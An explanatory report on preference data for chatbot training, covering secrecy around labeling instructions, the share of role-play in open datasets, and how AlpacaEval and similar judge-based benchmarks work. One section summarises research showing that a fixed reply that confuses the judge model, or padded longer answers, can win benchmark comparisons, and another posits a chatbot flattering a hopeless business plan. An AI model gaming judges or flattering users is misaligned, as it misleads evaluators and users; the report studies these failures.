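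Even the full document wouldn't explain every label. OpenAI says in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that its researchers also guided annotators through feedback on specific examples and informal conversations. The written instructions also changed during the project. Mercor treats such changes as normal, and its *Writing great instructions* recommends a shared spreadsheet for clarifications because newcomers struggle to catch up when decisions are scattered through a chat channel. A researcher interpreting an early label may therefore need the version of the instructions in force that week.

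### Rivals, users and old models

A large order of comparisons can reveal what a developer is working on. If a company suddenly buys thousands of comparisons of spreadsheet formulas, a rival can guess what it hopes to improve. The answers being compared may also come from an unreleased model.

This worry became visible in June 2025, when Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products. Reuters' sources said that Google planned to stop working with Scale and that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities. Vendors are discreet too. Surge AI's *Data that Speaks for Itself, Independence that Speaks Volumes* says that the company deliberately avoids discussing its work in public most of the time.

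In March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor through a compromised version of an open-source library. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), drawing on Wired's reporting, says the theft may have exposed several developers' labeling protocols and data selection criteria. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. The Next Web argues that a rival can copy a dataset more easily than the method behind it, which would give developers more reason to guard their labeling instructions than the labels themselves.

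It is unknown how much the leak helped anyone, but it doesn't seem to have deterred investors. According to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), Mercor was in talks by July to double its valuation to $20 billion, even though it had lost Meta's business because of the breach.

Comparisons are worth money even when the people making them work for free. Lambert reports that Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to businesses.

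Privacy matters most for feedback that developers collect in their own products. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers side by side and asked which is better, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These judgments need no paid annotators and come from people who have a use for the answer. But each judgment is attached to a conversation that may include a medical history or an employer's documents.

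About 80% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from customers. A notice had told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed, but that is not permission to publish it. OpenAI had annotators remove personal details before the prompts entered the training set. A public release would need more care, because a rare illness and the name of a small town can identify someone even after their name is removed. WildChat avoided part of the problem by asking users at the start for permission to share their chats, but a company can't go back and do that for years of old feedback.

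The last reason is that comparisons become less useful as models change. They work best when they are on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the model being trained, so developers collect new ones as the model changes. Meta did this in 14 stages for Llama 2. By the time a company might be willing to release a set, it has replaced the model that produced the answers, and outsiders may never have had access to that model. Instruction data stays useful longer because an answer written by a person doesn't depend on a particular model. Ai2 could still use No Robots for Tülu 3 a year after the dataset's release.

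A developer might not bother to publish preference data once it is old, but it also has less reason to keep that data secret. Comparisons of a retired model's answers reveal less about the next product than last month's comparisons do. Anthropic published HH-RLHF with answers from its own early models, and researchers still use it. Developers still have a reason to withhold old product feedback, because users' private conversations remain private after the model is retired.

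### What outsiders cannot check

Developers use annotators' judgments to turn their written intentions into model behaviour. Outsiders can sometimes see both the intentions and the behaviour. OpenAI, for example, has published a Model Spec since 2024 that describes how its models should behave, and anyone can try the models. But the annotators' comparisons are not public, and Lambert describes the link from data to behaviour as largely unaudited.

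Suppose a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan, though its developer's public specification requires honesty. The developer may have privately instructed annotators to reward encouragement. Or it may have instructed them to reward honesty, and they preferred the praise anyway. Or the labels may have been mostly sound, and training exaggerated a slight bias towards flattery. An outsider can show that the chatbot violates the specification but can't tell which of these happened. Each needs a different fix, since rewriting the instructions, for example, won't help if the annotators ignored the old ones.

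Much more is possible with open data. A researcher can take a sample of HelpSteer3-Preference and check whether the labels follow its published guidelines.

Outsiders can't confirm that private "human" data came from humans. Buyers can inspect the files and complain, but Lambert warns that they too find it increasingly hard to be sure that none of a vendor's data came from a language model.

Secrecy also makes it harder for new teams to learn the work. Many skip human comparisons and use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model, which is one reason some argue that post-training has no data commons. But open data alone wouldn't let these teams catch up. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warned that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires.

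Developers have a reasonable case for keeping the raw data private. A company that published its comparisons would be paying for its competitors' training, and it might also breach a contract or expose its users' private information. It can instead test its own work and report the results. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked annotators who had produced none of the training data to compare answers. These new annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original annotators did. But the test measured whether other people liked the answers, not whether the model followed the instructions, and readers had to trust OpenAI's account of it. OpenAI also cautioned that its methods didn't guarantee a match with the preferences of any broader group.

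A developer could also describe the data without releasing it. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI argues that information about training data helps the public hold developers to account even when the data itself stays private. The paper is about pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns to predict words. For preference data, a developer could publish the instructions, the number of prompts, how it recruited the annotators and how often they agreed. OpenAI released all of these for InstructGPT in 2022 without releasing the comparisons.

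Publishing the instructions given to annotators would not expose users' conversations. A vendor that helped write them might object, but the developer could negotiate permission to publish before signing the contract. Competition is the harder obstacle, because rivals could learn from the instructions how a developer resolves conflicts between helpfulness, honesty and safety. Outside auditors would need that same information most.

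## Which tasks do the open datasets cover, and how much of them is role-play?

Role-play accounts for between 1.4% and 5.1% of the prompts in the main preference datasets, so the common complaint that open data consists mainly of role-play and generic tasks is wrong about role-play there. It is closer to the truth about generic tasks, which are those that most adults could request and judge, such as a factual question or a short piece of writing. Some of the datasets, though, contain a lot of maths and code.

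### Three things people call role-play

Role-play usually means a conversation in which the model speaks as a character. A user might ask the model to be the captain of a smuggling ship and then try to start a mutiny. *PingPong* (Gusev, 2024) tests how well models do this. One model plays a character from a description, another plays the user, and two more score the conversation for consistency with the character, entertainment and fluency. The paper covers only role-play for entertainment, not other uses such as training mental health specialists.

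People also use "role-play" for a way of writing prompts in which a model adopts a different persona for each one, as GPT-4o did for Tülu 3's instruction data. The resulting prompts need not involve playing a character. For example, a model that adopts the persona of a beekeeper might write an algebra problem about hives, and a model trained on that problem practises algebra.

Paid workers can also role-play as users. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF talked to Anthropic's models because it was their job, so a worker who asked for help with a wedding speech may not have needed one. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) counts only 143 of these workers. Their prompts average 19 tokens (a token is a chunk of text, about three-quarters of an English word), compared with 70 in the LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset, which has a million conversations from about 210,000 internet addresses. People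 with a real problem may have more to explain or a document to paste in, though the two groups also used different models in different years.

Prompts written from personas or by paid workers can be about anything, so a count of role-play should include only those in which the model is supposed to play a character.

### What the open preference sets contain

In November 2025, Djuhera and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and the Magpie labelling framework to assign every prompt in five preference sets to one of twelve categories. Four of the sets are general: the Tülu 3 preference data, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and the ORPO mix, for which Maxime Labonne selected 44,218 pairs from earlier datasets. The fifth contains only code, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

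| Task (% of prompts) | Tülu 3 | UltraFeedback | ORPO mix | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 38.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
| Maths | 16.7 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 3.3 |
| Coding and debugging | 12.4 | 13.4 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| Creative writing | 9.8 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| Reasoning | 9.1 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Advice seeking | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
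| Data analysis | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Planning | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Editing | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Role-play | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| Other | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

These percentages work out to about 4,100 role-play pairs in the Tülu 3 data, 900 in UltraFeedback, 600 in the ORPO mix and 550 in HelpSteer2, or roughly 6,000 out of almost 390,000. Some are probably duplicates, since the Tülu 3 data reuses many UltraFeedback prompts. Djuhera and colleagues put role-play, editing, brainstorming and planning at 2–6% each in their discussion, but several values in their breakdown are below 2%.

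The UltraMix paper also gives two incompatible sets of figures for the Tülu 3 data, the biggest of the four sets. In a table comparing it with the UltraMix mixture, information seeking makes up 48.6% of the Tülu 3 data, reasoning 19.0%, coding 12.7% and maths 5.3%. That leaves 14.4% for the other eight categories, which account for 23.5% in the full breakdown. The full breakdown is probably right, because it adds up to 100% and matches the main discussion. It puts maths at a sixth of the data, compared with a twentieth in the comparison table. The comparison table has no figure for role-play.

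The labels are open to question. "You are a Roman senator. Explain why the republic fell" could be role-play or information seeking, and Magpie puts each prompt in only one category. Djuhera and colleagues chose Llama 3.3 because it had proved reliable in their earlier work, though mainly at judging difficulty and quality. But the labels would have to be very wrong for the claim about role-play to hold. Even if Llama missed two role-play prompts for every one it found, the true share would be under 5% in three of the sets and about 15% in HelpSteer2.

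The share of generic tasks is harder to determine, because none of the twelve categories corresponds to them. Leaving out maths, coding, reasoning, data analysis and "other" gives an upper limit of 55% for the ORPO mix, 58% for the Tülu 3 data, 70% for UltraFeedback and 86% for HelpSteer2. The true shares must be lower, since a question about drug interactions counts as information seeking but most adults couldn't judge the answer. Llama also rated most prompts as medium or hard. Generic tasks therefore probably make up most of HelpSteer2, but they may not be a majority in the Tülu 3 data or the ORPO mix.

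Instruction sets can have a very different mix, because their builders often commission or generate the prompts. Writing and brainstorming make up well over half of No Robots, whereas creative writing and brainstorming make up only 7–14% of each of the four preference sets. Part of that gap exists because the writing category that No Robots took from OpenAI includes more than creative work. The persona prompts that make up 30% of Tülu 3's instruction data, by contrast, are mainly maths and programming exercises.

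### What people use open models for

The complaint about role-play may come from figures on how people use models rather than from the datasets. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to hundreds of models. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that went through open models, and programming for another 15–20%. That role-play share is about 35 times the share in the Tülu 3 preference data.

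The figure depends heavily on how OpenRouter samples its data. It categorises a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses, taken only from users who agree to the analysis in exchange for a discount. With billions of requests, that sample is large enough, but the users who agree may not be typical. Someone paying for their own entertainment has more reason to accept the discount than a company with confidential documents, which would raise the role-play share.

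A Google text classifier then assigns the categories from at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. Role-play apps often put the character's description at the start, so the classifier's input may contain little else. It could therefore label a request for help with a tax return as role-play because the user addressed it to a fictional character.

The role-play category is also broad, covering everything Google's classifier labels as adult and some creative dialogue. For open and closed models together, nearly 60% of role-play tokens fell under role-playing games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content. If the mix was similar for open models alone, role-playing games made up about 31% of all their tokens.

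Counting tokens instead of requests gives long conversations more weight, because a chat app normally resends the whole conversation to the model with every new message. If each exchange adds 300 tokens, the platform would process 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 246,000 tokens over 40 exchanges, as many as for 820 separate 300-token questions. Programming gets even more weight, because coding requests routinely include over 20,000 tokens of input. Counting requests might therefore lower role-play's share relative to quick questions but raise it relative to programming.

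Even on OpenRouter, the share of role-play varied between groups of models. It made up about 33% of the tokens for open models from Chinese developers. For Alibaba's Qwen models, programming made up 40–60% of the tokens.

The 52% is best treated as a figure for 2025, because the category labels go back only to May of that year and OpenRouter's traffic has changed since the study. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts open models at 69.1% of the tokens that went to named models in one week of mid-2026. Aubakirova and colleagues put open models at about a third of all tokens in late 2025. Programming was more than half of all traffic on the platform by late 2025, and if much of it has since moved to open models, role-play's share of open-model traffic has probably fallen.

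### Role-play in chat logs

Many of the Tülu 3 preference prompts come from WildChat, so they could easily include role-play from it. Willison, in *What do people really ask chatbots?*, reports a Washington Post analysis by Merrill and Lerman, who sorted a random sample of 458 WildChat queries. Creative writing and role-play together made up 21%, homework help 18% and coding 7%. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Role-play is only part of the 21%, so it probably makes up well under a quarter of WildChat.

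Companies' own usage reports may not reliably measure role-play. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) raises the possibility that companies count erotic conversations under a broad category such as content creation. If so, a low figure for role-play could reflect the choice of categories.

To identify topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues grouped the user prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters by similarity of meaning, then had GPT-4 summarise the 100 prompts closest to the centre of each cluster. Five clusters were about coding and software, the most common subject, and three were about unsafe topics. According to Sumability's *Study Finds 10% of Real-World Chatbot Conversations Focus on Erotic Topics*, a second-hand summary, requests for explicit stories made up 5.71% of the sample and sexual role-play 3.91%. The second figure does not include any other role-play.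 Zheng and colleagues caution that two of the clusters contain many near-identical prompts, possibly submitted by scripts, and that the topics may not reflect real-world use.

The kinds of request also differed from model to model. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged user messages in about 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, compared with 3% for the smaller Vicuna-13B and 5% for GPT-4. Most of the Vicuna-33B replies the tool flagged were sexual. Users may have sought out a model that would comply with such requests, or a few heavy users may account for much of the difference. Either way, the models a site offers can affect the kind of data it collects.

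### The data from Chai

Large amounts of open role-play data exist outside the general-purpose sets. On the Chai app, people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, announced the release of 50 million partial conversations from the app. That is over a hundred times the number of pairs in the four preference sets, so simply adding up records could make role-play appear to dominate open data.

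The records aren't preference pairs, though. Each one ends with a single chatbot reply, and a full conversation appears once for every reply in it, so there are far fewer than 50 million conversations. The labels come from what users did next:

- whether the user kept chatting, and for how many more messages
- whether the user asked the chatbot to regenerate the reply
- how many stars the user gave it, which Chai asks for on 5% of replies

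Irvine and colleagues used these labels to train a reward model that predicts whether a reply will keep the user engaged. The chatbot writes several replies, and the app shows the user the highest-scoring one. In tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. The gains grew with more training data and hadn't levelled off at 24 million records, when a small reward model lengthened conversations by about 50%.

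The method avoids the cost of annotators, who might find it hard to judge how engaging a reply is. But engagement is only one part of quality, and the labels measure it crudely. The last reply gets the same label whether the user stopped chatting because they were bored or because their bus arrived.

A smaller Chai AI dataset, *20231012_chai_prize_reward_model_data* (2023), has 49,600 rows, about eight times the number of role-play pairs in the four general sets. Gusev also lists PIPPA, ChatHaruhi and Character-LLM among academic and community projects with open role-play data. Developers who want a role-play model can start with these datasets, but the general-purpose mixtures take their prompts mostly from other sources.

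### Why generic tasks are so common

Several explanations seem plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. One is that volunteers bring generic requests. Zheng and colleagues describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and acknowledge that people in other professions might use a chatbot differently. Someone testing a free chatbot can ask whatever comes to mind. An accountant with a client's file has good reason to avoid a site whose terms allow it to publish the conversation, but we can only infer that such users stay away, because nobody can count the requests people chose not to make.

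Another explanation is that ordinary annotators can judge generic tasks. Maths, coding, reasoning and data analysis make up 14% of HelpSteer2, which people rated, but 29% of UltraFeedback and 40% of the Tülu 3 data, which GPT models rated. Nvidia used specialists for the programming and science parts of HelpSteer3-Preference. These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the datasets also drew their prompts from different sources. HelpSteer2's prompts came mainly from ShareGPT, and the conversations people chose to share there may contain little maths, regardless of who rates the responses.

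If a model writes prompts by varying general requests, most of the results will also be general requests. Builders can change this by choosing a different starting point. The Tülu 3 data reuses UltraFeedback prompts but has over four times UltraFeedback's share of maths, partly because Lambert and colleagues had a model write maths problems for it. Builders seem most willing to do this where they can check the answers easily. A model given the persona of a probate lawyer can write a convincing question about a will, but somebody still has to know whether the answer is right. Builders who hope to do well on a benchmark such as AlpacaEval also have a reason to collect prompts like those in it.

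Safety filtering may partly explain why role-play is so rare in the preference sets when it is so common in use. A builder who removes sexual or violent prompts will lose some role-play with them, and Djuhera and colleagues found that a safety model rated 95–98% of the examples as safe. The models that write and judge the answers can also cause problems. In Gusev's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to answer in 28% of the English role-play conversations and GPT-4o in none, though some of these conversations were deliberate attempts to break the model's behaviour.

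Judge models were also only moderately good at telling whether a reply stayed in character. In English, the best combination of judges reached a correlation of 0.46 with human scores, where 1 means that both ranked the replies in the same order. For entertainment, the correlation was 0.65. These results are for 2024 models, but builders put together the Tülu 3 data that same year. It isn't known whether any of them left out role-play for this reason.

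### Is any of these datasets representative?

WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenRouter's traffic all come from real users, but their task shares differ so much that at most one could be typical of chatbot use in general. Suh and Chang show that the differences go beyond the mix of tasks; their classifier was right 53% of the time over seven datasets.

To rule out easy clues, they hid the chatbot's replies and deleted markers such as the placeholders that replace people's names in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They converted each conversation into a list of numbers with a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained a simple classifier on 40,000 conversations from each dataset. In a test with three of the datasets, where chance is 33%, the classifier was right 72.5% of the time with all of the user's messages and 68.8% with only the first. Using only the number of turns and words gave 38.8%, so length explains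 very little of the accuracy.

Topics and types of request don't explain much more, since the classifier lost little accuracy when Suh and Chang matched datasets on them. They also did the reverse, selecting conversations that the classifier scored alike. For LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, this almost removed the difference in what users were trying to do. Before the selection, about 13% of one dataset's conversations would have had to change category to match the other's mix. Afterwards, only 1.6% would have, little more than the 1.3% needed to match random halves of the same dataset. The classifier evidently detects most of the differences that the categories capture, as well as others that they miss.

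A developer could match WildChat's exact shares of role-play, homework and coding and still end up with recognisably different requests. A claim such as "21% of people's requests are creative" is too broad if it rests on WildChat alone, because the figure describes people who shared their chats in return for free access to a chatbot. The differences also carry over into training. When Suh and Chang trained models to imitate the users in each dataset, a classifier could identify from the new conversations which dataset a model had learned from.

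Their results don't show which dataset is closest to ordinary use, since there is no public sample of all chatbot conversations to compare the datasets with. They also don't show how much the differences would affect a reward model, because a classifier might rely on something trivial, such as which films or software people were discussing that year. A developer can partly check the effect by testing a reward model on requests from a source that supplied none of its training data.

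### Which languages are missing

Suh and Chang kept only English conversations, and Zheng and colleagues used only English ones to find topics. The preference sets are mostly English even without such filtering. Djuhera and colleagues found that English makes up 96–99% of every set they examined except the Tülu 3 data, where about 12% of the examples are in other languages, mainly French and German.

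That 12% is not far below the 17% of OpenRouter's tokens that Aubakirova and colleagues attribute to languages other than English, but the languages differ. Simplified Chinese leads on OpenRouter at 5.0%, followed by Russian at 2.5%, Spanish at 1.4% and Thai at 1.0%. The other non-English languages together make up about 7%. These figures probably understate demand, because people are less likely to use models that work poorly in their language. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains 154 languages, with Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish the most common after English, but it has no preference labels.

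Djuhera and colleagues left language out of their selection criteria because it had shown no significant link with performance after training. But they measured performance with standard English benchmarks, such as school maths problems and tests of general knowledge. A model trained on a dataset with no Arabic could do well on all of them and still write poor Arabic.

AI feedback could fill the gaps without annotators who speak each language, but its quality depends on the judge, and a judge that works well in English may not work in other languages. When Gusev compared judge models with human annotators on role-play, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall scores correlated at 0.55 with the human scores in both English and Russian. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, did as well in English but dropped to 0.25 in Russian.

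## How does AlpacaEval work, and how has it shaped the data people build?

AlpacaEval is an automatic test for chatbots. For each of 805 fixed prompts, a judge model compares the tested model's answer with a reference model's answer and picks the better one. The tested model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks its answer. AlpacaEval is also one suspected reason generic tasks are so common in open data.

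### Where the 805 prompts came from

AlpacaEval is named after Alpaca, an early open chatbot from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). According to Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), its developers used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples from 175 human-written ones, then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the generated examples. They also put a demo online, and visitors' requests showed what people asked such a chatbot.

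Those requests would have made a good test, but the demo's terms of use ruled out publishing them. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore built a substitute from the test sets of five public projects: 252 prompts from Self-Instruct, 188 from OpenAssistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. The prompts cover topics such as toys for imaginative play, the causes of the Great Depression and the skills a software engineer should list on LinkedIn.

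To check the substitute, they compared the win rates of 11 systems on it and on 200 real requests from the demo. The two sets of win rates were closely correlated (r² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit). But they had first removed unsafe requests, requests with personal details, and questions about the chatbot itself, and they describe the rest as relatively simple. AlpacaEval's prompts therefore resemble what people asked a small chatbot in the spring of 2023.

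Of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, 317 (39%) come from OpenAssistant and Anthropic's data, and both projects also produced open preference datasets. Part of the resemblance between AlpacaEval and open preference data therefore comes from shared prompt sources rather than from the benchmark's influence on the data.

### How two answers become a win rate

To score a model, a developer collects its answers to all 805 prompts. A program pairs each answer with a stored one from the reference model and shows both to the judge in random order. In the first version, the reference answers came from text-davinci-003 and the judge was GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo for both. It also counts the judge's confidence, so a 70% preference for the tested model is 0.7 of a win. The win rate is the average score per prompt, times 100, and the reference model scores exactly 50 against itself.

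The main attraction of AlpacaEval is its low price. *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a run costs under $10 and takes under three minutes. In the AlpacaFarm study, paying crowdworkers to judge one model on nearly the same prompts cost $242. A team comparing a dozen data mixes would pay at most $120 instead of about $2,900.

The judge also agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Li and colleagues collected four human verdicts on each of about 650 pairs of answers. The first version's judge matched the majority 69.2% of the time, while a single annotator matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. However, a rule that always picks the longer answer matched the majority 62.2% of the time, so much of the agreement may come from the judge and people both preferring longer answers.

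When one answer was clearly longer, the judge chose it 68% of the time and people chose it 64%. When only one answer contained a list, the judge chose it 69% of the time and people chose it 61%. Li and colleagues suspect that the human figures reflect how they collected the annotations more than what people really want, since crowdworkers often put style ahead of factual accuracy.

### Length control

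A preference for longer answers is easy to exploit. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the win rates.

| Model | Concise | Concise, length-controlled | Normal | Normal, length-controlled | Detailed | Detailed, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
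| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Without the correction, Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 were level under normal instructions, but Claude could pull almost nine points ahead just by writing more. The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It starts by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

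$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model, $m$ is the tested model and $b$ is the reference model. The first term is the general difference in quality between them. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The last term allows for prompts that suit one of the models better, with $\gamma_x$ standing for the difficulty of prompt $x$. The length-controlled win rate leaves out the length term and averages the rest over all prompts:

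$$\text{win rate}_{LC} = 100 \cdot \text{average}_x\; \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose that for one prompt the model term is −0.5 and the prompt term is +0.1, so the tested model would be slightly behind if length were ignored. Its answer is 600 characters longer than the reference answer, $s$ is 500 and $\phi$ is 0.9. The length term is then $0.9 \times \tanh(1.2) \approx 0.75$, which brings the total to 0.35 and the chance of a win to $\sigma(0.35) \approx 0.59$. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance falls to $\sigma(-0.4) \approx 0.40$. Because the tanh function flattens out, doubling the extra length to 1,200 characters would raise the uncorrected chance only from 59% to 62%.

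The regression can't distinguish padding from useful content. If a model writes more on prompts where it has more to say, and wins for that reason, the regression may attribute some of the win to length and remove it from the model's score.

Developers could also exploit the correction by cutting most answers to a few characters and keeping only the best ones whole, so that the regression would attribute the losses to short length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. They added a penalty that keeps $\phi$ small, which reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%.

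Length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's human voters from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). A high correlation is also easier to reach when models differ greatly in strength, so it is weaker evidence that AlpacaEval can separate two versions of the same model, as a developer comparing datasets needs to do.

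### MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and a reply that ignores the question

Many papers report AlpacaEval alongside two similar tests. One is MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. A judge model scores the answers from 1 to 10. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists MT-Bench's eight categories as writing, role-play, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, STEM knowledge, and the humanities and social sciences.

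Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users, and its judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes how the prompts were selected automatically based on seven qualities. It reports a cost of $20 per run and 98.6% agreement with Arena's rankings.

All three tests depend on the judge evaluating the answers correctly. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested this with a fake model that gives the same reply to every prompt without answering any of them. They first tried persuasive replies, such as a claim to have met every criterion for accuracy and relevance. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, gave these replies win rates below 1%.

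They then wrote a reply that confused the judge about which text it was supposed to compare. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 76.8%. An automated search for text to add to the reply raised that to 86.5%. They ran the search on prompts from UltraFeedback, not the benchmark's own, so the attack didn't depend on knowing the benchmark's questions.

| Test | Prompts | Best verified model, before October 2024 | Constant reply |
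|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 805 | 57.5 | 86.5 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 500 | 82.6 | 83.0 |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 80 | 8.96 | 9.55 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the constant reply's raw win rate was only 76.9%. Length control added almost ten points because the reply was short.

Zheng and colleagues present the attack as a proof of concept, and it doesn't show that real models earned their scores this way. Anyone who read the replies would notice the attack, but a leaderboard can list a score without anyone reading them. AlpacaEval's maintainers reran only models in the top five, and only when the developer asked.

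### What these tests leave out

AlpacaEval consists of single requests in English and doesn't check for harmful answers. MT-Bench stops after two turns. Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, which limited them to 12,000 characters. None of the three benchmarks can show whether a model stays in character for forty messages or finds the one unusual clause in a long contract. Li and colleagues found that judge models give more weight to style than to content such as facts, so specialist questions are a problem even when a test includes them.

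Open preference datasets have similar gaps, since they too are mostly English and general. The tests could have caused those gaps, or the datasets and tests could share them because both drew on the same volunteers and public websites.

### Did the tests change the data?

Researchers pair UltraFeedback with AlpacaEval so often that the two can seem to have been designed together. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports training on UltraFeedback and testing on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses versions of UltraFeedback and evaluates on AlpacaEval 2.

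This habit makes training methods easier to compare. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) takes most of the scores in one AlpacaEval table from the paper on SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO. That was possible because the new method used the same preference data and judge. With a new dataset, the researchers would have had to train and test every rival method again.

The convention has probably kept UltraFeedback's prompts in use longer than their quality alone would have. Researchers may keep the prompts even when they replace everything else. *S-SPPO* (2026) takes about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, discards the answers, and uses a small preference model to label new ones. But this doesn't show that AlpacaEval influenced which prompts Cui and colleagues chose for UltraFeedback in 2023.

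High scores are also ambiguous evidence. GPT-4 models labeled both UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 preference data, so a model trained on those labels learns to write responses that a model closely related to AlpacaEval's judge rates highly, whether or not anyone intended to optimize for the test.

Length is the clearest example. When Dubois and colleagues introduced length control, open models tuned on preferences fell furthest in the rankings. One of them, a version of Mistral, averaged 2,521 characters per answer and fell eight places, while the June 2023 GPT-4 averaged 1,140 and rose 20. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers. The pattern could also have arisen without anyone targeting the benchmark. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, training on preferences made answers longer with both human and simulated feedback.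 Even using a reward model to select the best of 16 answers raised the average length from 278 characters to 570.

The scarcity of role-play in preference data suggests that dataset builders did not simply copy the tests' mix of tasks. Role-play is one of MT-Bench's eight categories, but it makes up only 1.5% of prompts in UltraFeedback and in the Tülu 3 preference data, both released after MT-Bench.

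The most direct evidence that AlpacaEval has shaped preference data comes from Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues tried eleven mixes of preference prompts and compared the resulting models on nine tests, including AlpacaEval 2, so at least one team behind a major open recipe used the benchmark to judge its data. In a playful appendix about whether AlpacaEval is useful, they also admit they have an incentive to maximise the score "even if we don't like it", because a smaller lab needs the attention.

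But AlpacaEval seems to have had little effect on this comparison. On the average of all nine tests, the best mixes were the one without maths prompts (54.4), the standard mix (54.3) and the one without code prompts (53.6). Without AlpacaEval in the average, the same three mixes come first in the same order, and the same two come last.

Adding more chat prompts to the standard mix didn't raise the AlpacaEval score either. The score went from 45.4 to 44.7, while removing the code prompts lowered it to 40.6. Ettinger and colleagues concluded that the kind of prompt in the data doesn't necessarily match the kind of task the model gets better at. A builder who cared only about AlpacaEval might therefore want to include code prompts.

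This is one experiment by one team, and one-point differences could be noise. It also started from an existing pool of prompts, so it can't show whether the pool's builders chose those prompts with AlpacaEval in mind.

### Chatbot Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are cheap substitutes for Chatbot Arena, which turns its visitors' votes into scores with a Bradley-Terry model. If companies tune their models to Arena, its scores are distorted, and tests that agree with it share the distortion. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million votes and argued that companies were tuning their models this way. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

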